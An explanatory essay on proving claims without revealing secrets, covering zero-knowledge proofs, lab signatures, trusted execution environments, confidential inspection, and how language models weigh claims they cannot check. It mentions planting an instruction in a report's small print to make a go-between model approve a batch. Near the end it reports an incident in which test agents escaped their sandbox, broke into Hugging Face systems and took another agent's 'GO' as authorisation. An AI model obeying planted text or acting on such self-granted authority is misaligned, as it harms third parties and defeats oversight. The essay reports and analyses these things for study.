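A standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, either switches them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they switched. If the balls are different colours, you will be right every time. If they are the same colour, you can only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers your friend can be confident that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

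This procedure has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest speaker can convince the listener.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a dishonest speaker has almost no chance of convincing the listener.
- **Zero knowledge:** the listener learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Your friend makes the test hard by switching the balls unpredictably. A proof published for everyone has no such friend, so in the Fiat–Shamir method the speaker computes the challenges from a hash of its own secret material. The speaker can't choose easy challenges, because any change to the material produces a completely different set.

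With modern systems, a speaker can run an ordinary public program on a secret file and prove that it produced a certain output. A battery supplier might use a program that reads a test report and outputs "pass" if every temperature is below 60°C. The buyer never sees the temperatures, but it must read the program, because the proof shows only that this program output "pass". If the program ignores half the readings, the proof will still be valid but will mislead the buyer.

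### Google's proof about a secret circuit

Bitcoin and Ethereum rely on a kind of cryptography that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. In March 2026, a team from Google and other institutions estimated that such a computer would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of quantum memory), about a twentieth of the previous estimate. The team published the estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) but withheld the quantum circuits behind it, which are the sequences of operations that the computer would carry out.

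*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that publishing the circuits could show attackers how to carry out the attack, but publishing an unsupported estimate could also do harm, since unfounded fear can damage confidence in a currency. The team therefore published zero-knowledge proofs for two circuits that perform "point addition", the most computationally demanding step in the attack. One uses at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The other uses 1,425 qubits but only 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

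For each circuit, a public program took the secret file and published its hash. It then generated 9,024 test inputs from the file itself, simulated the circuit on each one, and checked the answers, the qubits and the average number of gates. The attack still works if the circuit occasionally gives a wrong answer, so the team only needed to show that it was right at least 99% of the time. A circuit that was wrong more often than that would pass all the tests with a probability of at most

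0.99^9,024 ≈ 2^−130.

The number of tests has to be this large because a dishonest speaker could keep making small changes to a faulty circuit until the test inputs happened to miss the fault. With 1,000 tests, a circuit that was wrong 1% of the time would pass after about 23,000 attempts on average, which a computer could feasibly make. With 9,024 tests, it would take far more attempts than any computer could make.

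What the proof establishes is much narrower than the headline. It shows that the team has a circuit of a certain size that adds points correctly on 9,024 inputs. The full attack requires 28 such additions, each with some extra work to look up values in a table, so its total number of gates is

28 × (gates per addition + 3 × 2^16).

This gives about 81 million gates for the first circuit and 64 million for the second, within the 90 million and 70 million that the team announced. The estimate that an attack would take minutes on half a million physical qubits also requires assumptions about the error rate and speed of future hardware. The proof only had to cover the secret part. It leaves out this later reasoning, which the paper sets out for other experts to check.

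Readers disagreed about the proof's value. In an online discussion, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, one participant called it arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. Danylo Yakymenko, commenting on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, objected that the proof was not what Google said it was, because it showed only that a circuit had run. The two were partly discussing different claims. The proof could be better than peer review at establishing the circuit's size and still provide no evidence about when anyone will build the computer.

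### A false proof that passed

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits announced a proof of a circuit that seemed better than both of Google's, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking software accepted the proof, but no such quantum circuit existed. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company exploited mistakes in the program that examined the secret file. One mistake let gates run without being counted, and another let the circuit do things that a real quantum circuit cannot.

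The underlying cryptography worked, and the proof correctly showed that the program had accepted the file. But the program accepted files it should have rejected. Babbush and colleagues published a corrected version on 15 April. Trail of Bits said the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims and that it had no evidence Google had used them.

As with a DNA match, the listener must allow for errors in the checking as well as for luck. The chance of a false claim passing by luck is only 2^−130. But if the listener thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that a speaker with a false claim would find and exploit an error in the checking, the likelihood ratio of the proof cannot exceed 50, however many tests the program runs. That may still be enough to act on. The listener should trust a program that many people have tried to break more than one that the speaker recently wrote for a single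 sale.

Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptography. It found the mistakes only because Google had published its program with clear instructions. A buyer's agent should refuse a proof if the supplier won't let the agent inspect the program.

### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June 2026, Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, announced in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that a researcher outside Google, André Schrottenloher in Rennes, had worked out how to build similar circuits. Schrottenloher had read the Google team's earlier publications and combined their ideas. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gives the full design and the code. His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer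 Toffoli gates, and they succeeded on 10,000 random inputs.

This reconstruction is better evidence that such circuits are possible than the proof is, since anyone can now examine one. Others have already improved on it. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to reduce the resources needed for the same operation. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), which came from that competition, reports a circuit with 1,419 qubits and an average of 1.356 million Toffoli gates, with no detected failures on 100,000 inputs. Both the qubit and gate counts are below the limits that Google proved for its lower-gate circuit, although the two teams count differently, which prevents a strict comparison.

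Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly. He had not expected the secret to last the year, partly because the team had explained a key technique in a paper published four months earlier. He also gives three reasons why such proofs will often fail to protect research. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. And criminals and governments learn from the proof whom to threaten or coerce to get the solution.

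These reasons apply most strongly to discoveries that other people can repeat. They apply less to the battery supplier's measurements, because nobody can reconstruct the temperatures of particular cells from published papers. But even a proof that reveals nothing beyond its statement can give away too much if the statement is valuable. If the supplier proves that cells with an unusually cheap electrolyte pass the safety test, its rivals learn that such an electrolyte exists and who has the recipe.

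### Proving something about the battery tests

A supplier that cannot send its report could commit to it with a hash and then prove that the file behind the hash contains results for twenty cells, all below the temperature limit. The buyer would learn that the results meet the limit without seeing them or the recipe. The buyer should decide in advance what it needs to know, and the supplier should prove only that. If the buyer could keep asking for new proofs, first that every temperature was below 60°C, then 55°C, then 50°C, it would eventually learn the highest temperature.

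Proofs that lower the cost of disclosure would also change what a refusal means. In the previous section, suppliers stayed silent if their quality score was below twice that cost. If a proof protected the recipe and reduced the cost from 0.1 to 0.02, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.04. "The report contains trade secrets" would then be a much weaker excuse for providing nothing. A contract that forbids the supplier to reveal whether the batch passed would still be a good excuse, because a proof would reveal that result.

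However, neither tool shows that the measurements are real. A supplier that never tested its batteries can type twenty made-up temperatures into a file, commit to it, and give a valid proof that every number is below the limit. Since a dishonest supplier can do this almost as easily as it can make the bare claim, the likelihood ratio barely changes and remains too low to justify the order. Google did not have this problem, because its secret file was the circuit itself. The program could test it directly, whereas no program can test a battery by reading a file about it.

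### Signing the data at source

A digital signature can provide part of the link the buyer needs between the file and the battery. The laboratory signs each report with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the laboratory signed exactly that report. The supplier can then prove that it has a report with a valid signature from this laboratory and that every temperature in that report is below the limit. An untruthful supplier can no longer invent the numbers without the laboratory's help. The test equipment could also sign each reading, so that nobody at the laboratory could change the data afterwards without making the signature invalid.

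If nobody can forge a report, a proof that one exists has a likelihood ratio of 10, the same as a claim backed by a large enough bond, and that is enough to justify the buyer's order.

The signature must cover more than the temperatures, though. A bad batch has a 5% chance of passing any one test through laboratory error. If its supplier can pay for five independent tests and use only the best one, the chance of getting at least one pass is

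1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23.

The likelihood ratio then falls to about 2.2 and the buyer's belief to 0.60, so the buyer should not order. To prevent this, the laboratory could number every test of a batch and include the total in the signed report. The supplier would then have to prove that its passing result came from the only test, or reveal how many others there were. The report should also include the date, the version of the standard and the serial numbers of the cells, so the supplier can't reuse an old report for a new batch.

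Even then, the supplier may have chosen its best cells for the laboratory or put false labels on cells from another factory, and a faulty sensor can sign a wrong temperature. An inspector who picks the cells from the warehouse can address the first two problems, and regular calibration can address the third, but both checks are separate from the cryptography. A buyer that accepts the proof also trusts that the laboratory is honest and has kept its key secret.

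### Proofs about model outputs and web pages

The time and hardware needed to generate a proof depend mainly on how much computation it covers. Google's proof covers billions of processor steps. Trail of Bits needed about four hours to generate its false proof on a machine with four NVIDIA H100 AI chips. Checking twenty temperature logs against a limit takes far less computation, so time and hardware should not be the main obstacle for the battery supplier.

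A proof about a language model would let a supplier show that a particular model had read its confidential report and judged that the batch met the standard. Such proofs take more computation, because a model performs billions of operations for every word it writes. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Chen, Tang and Kang's *ZKTorch* (2025), which converts many kinds of models into provable form, was up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. But leading models are much larger, and an agent may call its model hundreds of times during a negotiation. At 15 minutes each, 200 calls would take 50 hours to prove.

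It is usually better to prove only the step that matters, and to use an ordinary program for it instead of a model if one will do. A proof that a model judged the batch safe does not show that the judgement was right. The supplier could also run the model on several versions of the report, or with differently worded questions, and prove only the most favourable answer. The buyer should therefore fix the model and the question in advance.

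Web data raises the problem of honest inputs again. The laboratory may not sign its reports, but its website may show the supplier that the batch passed. The supplier could easily fake a screenshot of that page. It could also fake a saved copy of the encrypted connection, because its computer and the website share the same secret keys. Tools such as the open-source TLSNotary solve this by involving another party during the connection. The supplier and this party each hold part of the key, so the supplier can't forge the page and the other party can't read it. The supplier can then reveal a single line, such as the result, and keep the rest hidden.

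This method is attractive for an agent that deals with many companies because the laboratory doesn't have to change anything. The method is slower than an ordinary connection and uses much more data, so it suits a short page better than a large file of measurements. If the buyer's agent takes the other party's role, it doesn't have to worry that a third party is colluding with the supplier. The agent still learns only what the website showed, so a page that the supplier can edit is no stronger evidence than the supplier's own claim.

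## Having the evidence examined in confidence

With a zero-knowledge proof, the buyer gets answers only to the questions they think to ask. Somebody has to read the supplier's report to judge it as a whole, but the supplier may fear what a reader would do with it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described this problem for anyone who sells information. Buyers can't tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost".

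The battery buyer wants batteries, not information, but the supplier's report creates the same problem because it contains the electrolyte recipe. Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep property rights in the use of their information. He thought the law could protect those rights only partly, because using information reveals some of it and employees carry it from firm to firm. A buyer who can't inspect the information may instead rely on the average value of such information in the past, as the earlier buyer did when paying the average price for a batch whose supplier had proved that it could not disclose its evidence.

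A nondisclosure agreement helps only if the supplier can discover misuse and prove it in court. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research on 1,600 start-ups that found many never formed relationships with investors because the founders feared imitation. The alternative is to let a person or machine read the report without being able to pass on its contents.

### An inspector who reads it for the buyer

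The supplier could show the report to an engineer whom both sides trust, and the engineer could tell the buyer whether it supports the claim. The security firms that reviewed Anthropic's undisclosed vulnerabilities did this. An inspector needs the evidence itself, not the speaker's description of it, as two American court cases about DNA software show. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, reports that a California court refused a defendant access to the source code of the program TrueAllele because it considered published descriptions and validation studies enough. A New Jersey court later granted access to the same program's code, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. The defence could also point to a code audit of FST, a program based on the same method.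 The audit had found that FST left out some of the less informative DNA locations, a step that its documentation did not reveal and that made guilt look more likely than it was.

British courts use confidential inspection when the evidence is a state secret. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) explains that in a closed material procedure, the government relies on evidence that it does not show to the other party. The judge reads it, and so does a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who represents the excluded party's interests. Parliament extended this procedure to ordinary civil cases in 2013. Before then, according to the UK Government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), courts could protect such material only by excluding it, so neither side could use it. The government therefore had to settle some claims that it might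 have been able to defend, and claimants could lose evidence that would have helped them.

The excluded party loses the chance to answer the evidence. After special advocates read the secret material, they generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent. They can spot a contradiction within the file, but they can't ask that person whether a meeting it describes took place. QEB, a barristers' chambers, quotes Lord Bingham on this problem in a 2007 case about terrorism suspects. He said a client normally tells the advocate where opposing witnesses are vulnerable and what evidence could rebut them, but may be unable to do so without knowing the allegation. The client may also lose the case without learning why, since the public judgment leaves out the secret part.

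The battery buyer would have a milder version of this problem. It might recognise the report's serial numbers as those of cells it returned last spring, but the engineer would see nothing wrong. The buyer should therefore tell the engineer everything relevant, including the serial numbers of past deliveries, before the engineer opens the report.

### Passing intelligence to an international body

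Governments face a similar choice when their spies find that another country is breaking a treaty. Publishing the evidence puts pressure on the violator but may reveal how the spies got it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, quote a 1963 internal memo warning that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but kept them to itself.

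Publishing the conclusion without the sensitive details is a poor compromise, because the government usually has a stake in the outcome and has removed the details that could overcome suspicion of its motives. Showing the full evidence only to close allies may not help either. In Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States trusts Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

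An international organisation can take the evidence in confidence, have its experts compare it with other sources, and publish only the conclusions. If it also has its own inspectors, it can treat the intelligence as a tip. A secret satellite image might lead nuclear inspectors to a particular building, and they could then publish what they found there without mentioning the image. This is also fairer to the accused country, which can see and answer the new evidence. The battery buyer could use the same method. If the confidential report suggests that the cells are weakest in the cold, the engineer could test a few cells from the warehouse at low temperature and give the buyer those results.

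Such an organisation must be able to keep secrets, and other countries must believe that it is competent and neutral. A record of rejecting bad information helps convince them. The secrecy need not be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson (2019) that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but the systems still kept most others out. Their paper, *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) considers such sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements, although it creates risks for both the organisation and the intelligence agencies.

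However, the government still decides what to hand over. An inspector can vouch for the documents in a file but cannot confirm that the file is complete, so a government can influence an organisation's findings by leaving documents out. For the same reason, the battery engineer should get the complete record directly from the laboratory.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Even an honest engineer who examines a secret recipe can't forget it, and may work for a rival next year. If a program examines the recipe instead, its memory can be erased afterwards, which keeps the recipe secret provided that nobody has copied the memory first. To prevent such copying, the program can run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to shield it from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so the owner and the machine's other software see only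 scrambled data.

The buyer and the supplier also need to know that the right program is running in a real TEE, which may be on another continent. Remote attestation tells them in three steps:

1. **Measurement.** When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of its code and initial data.
2. **Signature.** The processor puts this hash into a short statement, together with a random number that the buyer's agent has just sent and a public encryption key belonging to the program. It signs the statement with a secret key held in the chip. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer shows that the key is genuine.
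3. **The listener's check.** The buyer's agent checks the signature, the certificate and whether the chip has the latest security updates. It also looks for its own random number, which shows that the statement is new. Finally, it builds the program from source code that both sides have read, hashes the result and compares the two hashes. If they match, it can encrypt its data so that only this program can read them.

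The supplier's agent makes the same checks before it sends the report. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program does its job well or whether the report is true. A faulty program, like the one that accepted Trail of Bits' false proof, would pass all three steps, and so would a good program given an invented report.

A language model cannot tell on its own whether it is running in a TEE, because it computes the same way on any machine. Bottazzi and Park (2026) point out in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that a model has only the information in its context window. An ordinary program should therefore do the check and refuse to send the report if the check fails. The next section describes how models respond when they must weigh an attestation themselves.

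### Negotiating inside a TEE

Stephenson and colleagues propose that two AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), in what they call an NDAI agreement. The seller's agent brings the full details of an invention, and the buyer's agent brings a budget it cannot exceed. The seller's agent reveals the invention, and the agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the program in the TEE sends the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either declines, or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

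In their model, the invention is worth ω if the buyer invests in it, but only a share α of that if the seller develops it alone. Without protection, the buyer would take whatever the seller revealed, so the seller reveals nothing and is left with αω. Inside the TEE, the agents divide the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of

P = ω(1 + α)/2.

Suppose the invention is worth €1 million with the buyer's investment and €400,000 without it. The price is then €700,000, and each side is €300,000 better off than without a deal. The main theorem is that the seller discloses everything and the deal goes through at this price if both agents faithfully serve the people they represent and the invention is not too valuable for the TEE to protect. If the invention is too valuable, the seller reveals only as much as the TEE can protect, which is still better for both sides than no disclosure.

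The buyer's agent must also be able to judge what it sees. The model assumes that a seller cannot make an invention look more valuable than it is. This is reasonable for a design that the agent can test inside the TEE, as Google's program tested the secret circuit, but much less so for a battery report, which can make a bad batch look good.

An agent that sees the whole invention can think of questions that proofs about parts of it would not prompt. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives a valid proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds, but the item is an elephant. The buyer did not think to ask how much water it drinks, but an agent that could see the elephant would know to ask.

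The paper also considers random mistakes by the buyer's agent about the price. The seller's agent rejects any offer that is too low, and the budget limits any overpayment. In one example, the seller receives 60% of an invention's value, inventions are worth between 0 and 1, and the buyer's budget is 0.6. The buyer stops profiting on average once errors range up to 0.4 in either direction without the budget limit, or up to 0.6 with it. But half of all deals fail in this example, because any underpayment ends the negotiation. The errors are also random, whereas a seller's agent might deliberately talk the buyer's agent into paying more. The budget would still cap the loss on each deal, but the average loss could be much larger.

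Even after deletion, both sides know whether there was a deal. A dishonest buyer could instruct its agent to decline unless the electrolyte contains a certain compound, then repeat the session for other compounds. Ten yes-or-no outcomes are enough to distinguish 1,024 recipes. The supplier should therefore limit the number of sessions and inspect the buyer's instructions for each one, or at least the part that decides whether to accept.

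Agents may also fail to use the protection. Bottazzi and Park tested confidential negotiation between language models in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and keep their planned moves secret. They expected confidentiality to produce more alliances, but the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models did not recognise that they were protected.

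### When someone can open the machine

How valuable a secret can a TEE protect? Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting it among several cloud companies, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. If p is the probability that someone catches the colluders and C is what each would then lose, collusion does not pay as long as

ω ≤ kpC/(1 − p).

In their example, any three of five companies can reconstruct the secret. With p at 4.4% and C at $7.5 billion, based on a rough estimate of future profits from such services, the limit is about $1 billion. But this value of p assumes that a conspiracy of three is much easier to detect than three separate break-ins. If it is no easier to detect, p falls to 1.5% and the limit to about $340 million.

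The formula is about companies with billions to lose, but a single person with access to the machine could carry out several attacks that academic researchers published in 2025, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The attacker fits a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, using equipment that costs about $50 to $1,000. Some of the attacks work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and these repetitions reveal secrets. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation for the agreed program while running a different one on an unprotected computer. Intel and AMD, whose processors were among the targets, responded that their TEEs are not designed to stop attackers with physical access.

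These attacks could expose the supplier's recipe to someone who reads the memory, or give the buyer a false result with a genuine-looking signature. Attestation is still good evidence that the machine hasn't been compromised by an attacker who can reach it only over the internet, but it is weak evidence that the owner hasn't compromised it. The buyer should therefore not accept an attestation from a server in the supplier's own building. If the supplier owns the server and nobody else can inspect it, p is close to zero, and so is the value of the secrets that are safe under the formula.

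It is safer to use a data centre whose operator has no interest in the sale. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding "proof of cloud", evidence that the chip is in such a data centre. Without it, someone could take a signing key from one chip and use it to impersonate a protected machine anywhere.

### A model that works for neither side

The companies could use a single model as a go-between instead of sending two agents into the TEE. The model would read the supplier's report and the buyer's requirements, give one of a few agreed answers, such as "meets the standard" or "does not", and then lose its memory of both. The broker in the Minimum-Necessary Communication experiments had a similar role.

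A model can notice problems that nobody listed in advance, such as a laboratory using an old version of the standard, whereas a fixed program cannot. It can also work through thousands of invented reports beforehand, more than an engineer could, so both companies can measure how often it misses a fault. But it may do worse on a real report, because the supplier has a reason to mislead it and could, for example, add a sentence to the small print telling the model to approve the batch.

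The supplier could also practise on its own copy of the model. Suppose the model wrongly approves 2% of failing reports. If the supplier can try 50 versions of a report, and the model's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

The laboratory should sign the report and send it directly to the go-between, so the supplier cannot reword it. As with a proof about a model's output, the companies should agree in advance on the model and the question. Agreeing on the possible answers too protects the supplier, since a buyer that could ask anything might ask for the recipe.

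A go-between may add little as a second check if it runs on the same underlying model as the buyer's agent, because a report that fools one will probably fool the other.

### Disclosing only to someone who has made a commitment

Confidential inspection stops the buyer from copying the recipe, but the buyer can still learn what it wanted to know and then decline to pay, which is the other half of Arrow's paradox. To prevent this, the supplier could disclose only after the buyer has committed to what it will do with the answer.

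DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, explain why this matters with an example of two countries close to war over territory. The first country offers to divide the territory but doesn't know whether the second country's army is strong or weak. The second could prove its army is strong by letting inspectors in, but it refuses because they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong second country goes to war. Unravelling fails here because the second country can't prove its strength without also revealing the weak point, just as the battery results and the recipe are in the same report.

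To solve this, each country submits a program that can read the other's. The second country's program reveals the army's strength and the weak point only if the first country's program will respond with a fair division and no attack. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and takes the action that best punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it. That includes efficient outcomes that players could not reach by disclosing unconditionally.

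There is a risk of an endless loop, since each program waits to see whether the other will disclose. To break it, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A dishonest player can exploit this, but can gain at most

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff that any player can get in the game. If ε is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of u.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency at the time. A player has to show that the program it shares is the one that will act, and sharing it may reveal private information. They suggested that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report back only what the programs agree to disclose. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. *Learning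 to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

Attestation could solve the first problem by showing which program is running. It doesn't help much if the program is a language model, because nobody can read billions of parameters and tell what the model will do. A short conventional program could enforce the commitment instead. For example, it could take the buyer's payment before the report goes in, then pay the supplier if the report passes and refund the buyer if it doesn't. Both companies could read such a program in a few minutes, and neither agent could back out once the program had started.

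### Whom the battery buyer must still trust

The supplier and buyer could combine these methods as follows:

1. An independent inspector picks twenty cells from the warehouse. The laboratory tests them, and signs a file containing the raw readings, the serial numbers and the number of times it has tested the batch.
2. The companies agree on a program that contains a go-between model, a fixed question and the terms of the order. They run it in a TEE at a data centre that neither of them controls.
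3. Both agents check the attestation. The buyer deposits its payment, and only then does the laboratory send the encrypted file.
4. The program checks the signature, and the model reads the file. The program then either places the order or refunds the buyer, and deletes its copy of the file.

The buyer never sees the recipe, and the supplier knows that the buyer will pay if the report passes. But both still depend on several other parties:

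| Trusted party | What the buyer needs from it | What the supplier needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | A fair sample of this batch | A fair sample of this batch |
| Laboratory | Accurate results and a full count of tests | Secrecy about the recipe |
| Chip manufacturer | Attestations that nobody can forge | Memory that nobody else can read |
| Data centre operator | No tampering with the machine | No copying from the machine |
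| Reviewers of the program | No order without a passing report | No leaks, and complete deletion |
| Go-between model | Attention to faults in the report | No rejection of a sound report |

The arrangement can make the evidence stronger, but it also adds new ways to cheat. In the earlier examples, half of the good batches and 5% of the bad ones had a passing report, which gave a signed report a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose the model, by reading the raw data, rejects three in five of the passing reports for bad batches and none of those for good ones. Only 2% of bad batches would then get through, and the ratio would rise to 25. But if suppliers without an acceptable report can still get a false pass 3% of the time, by forging an attestation or fooling the model, the ratio is

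(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03) / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 10.4.

The buyer's belief still rises from 0.4 to 0.87, which is enough to justify the order, but the result is hardly better than the signed report alone. If false passes could happen more than about 10% of the time, the buyer should decline.

If the batteries fail after six months, the buyer will want to know whether the model missed something, but the program will have deleted the file. The program should therefore give both companies the file's hash before it deletes the file, and the laboratory should keep the original. An arbitrator could then read the original in confidence and use the hash to confirm that it is the same file the model read.

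## How language models respond to claims they cannot check

A buyer's agent that reasoned well would change its belief in response to a claim of undisclosed evidence only as much as the likelihood ratio justifies. Language models don't normally calculate that ratio unless asked. They rely on habits of trust learned in training, so they may give an unsupported claim too much weight or a well-supported one too little.

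The supplier's agent could appeal to these habits by claiming a status, such as representing an accredited laboratory, or by mentioning tests without providing them. It could also offer something the buyer's agent can check. In experiments published in 2026, models responded to all three approaches, and mentioning evidence sometimes worked almost as well as providing it.

### Sycophancy and epistemic vigilance

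Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can reward a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma and colleagues presented evidence for this in 2023, and it became the usual explanation for sycophancy. But Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that large models agreed with users' stated opinions even before this training, and that the training neither added to the tendency nor removed it.

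Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that each account explains a different behaviour. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of small open models, from base models that had only learned to predict text to finished chatbots. Before some questions they added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They then measured the model's lead, the logarithm of the odds of its own answer against B, with and without that sentence:

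push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim.

The model switches to B only if the claim shifts it toward B by at least as much as it originally favored its first answer over B. A chatbot may therefore switch less often than its base model because it was more certain to begin with, even if the claim influences both equally.

Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, so models first learn this deference from their pretraining text. Base models mostly did not drop an answer because the user objected, but every later version did. When the objection named another answer, most later versions gave up answers they were confident in nearly as readily as ones they were unsure of. A supplier's agent might therefore get a model to accept its claim by repeating it without adding evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classes such reversals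 as a form of sycophancy, along with "unwarranted deference", where a model leaves the user to make a judgement that it should help with.

The supplier is not the user of the buyer's agent, so a tendency to please users might not extend to the supplier. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would, to test whether approval matters. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that models treat such a claim as information about the question. If so, a claim from another agent could influence them in the same way.

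The buyer's agent needs epistemic vigilance, the ability to accept sound information from others and reject unsound information. The term comes from a 2010 paper by Dan Sperber and colleagues. A vigilant listener considers whether the speaker is likely to know and whether they have a reason to mislead. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that people learn early in childhood to track who has been accurate, and that adults find scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

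### Deferring to a speaker's status

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested how much a job title alone can change a model's answer. The study gave 11 open models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, and added one line saying, without giving a reason, that a certain person thought the answer was, for example, B. In medicine, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

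The models tended to follow a person's endorsement more when that person was more senior. The eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of the questions in one medical set correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 36 points when a physician did. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident in its answers.

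Following the physician can be reasonable, because a physician is probably more reliable on medicine than a model that scores 54% on the exam, and the model had no way to identify the wrong endorsements. The weakness is that the model accepts the title, even though anyone can type "board-certified physician". A claim of status that is this easy to make deserves no more trust than an equally easy claim to have test results. Mammen and colleagues also report that models trained to reason were about as susceptible as the others, but they read each answer directly from the model's output probabilities without letting it write out its reasoning, so the comparison is a poor test of whether reasoning helps.

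In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the user gave one wrong answer and attributed another to a university professor. When models changed their answer, they more often chose the professor's, even though the professor existed only in the prompt.

Robinson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which an agent acted on authority nobody had given it. During a security test, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that its task did not permit it to harm real infrastructure. Another then wrote "GO" on an improvised message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

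### Mentioning evidence without showing it

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of claiming "I have evidence but cannot share it". The closest is another comparison by Shapira and colleagues. They took questions that four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) had answered correctly, and introduced a wrong answer in one of three ways. The user said they believed the wrong answer, the user said a lookup tool had returned it, or the model called the tool itself and received it.

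The tool was among the most persuasive sources in the study, well ahead of the user's belief. But for most models, the user's report of what the tool had returned was nearly as persuasive as the tool itself. A user can type such a report whether or not the tool exists. If models treat laboratories like lookup tools, a seller's statement that "the laboratory passed this batch" could persuade a buyer's agent almost as much as a result the agent obtained from the laboratory. The experiment differs from this case because the user had nothing to sell and was not refusing to show anything.

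In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) had four models rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then rate them again after reading an opposing claim. The studies cited as evidence existed only as sentences in the prompt. Qi and Lerman varied who cited the evidence, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its supposed quality, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200.

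Their main score is

trust elasticity = points moved towards the opposing claim / (authority level × evidence level),

with both levels running from 1 to 4. The division can hide what a model did. When the Reddit user disputed a claim about daily step counts, Grok-3's scores were 2.00, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.50 as the evidence improved. Multiplying back shows that Grok moved two points every time, so it responded to the large trial no more than to the pilot study.

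Qi and Lerman also counted how often a high-status source moved a model further than a low-status one when the evidence was weak. Averaged over the 12 claims, this happened in about 75% of comparisons for GPT-4o and between 34% and 46% for the other three models.

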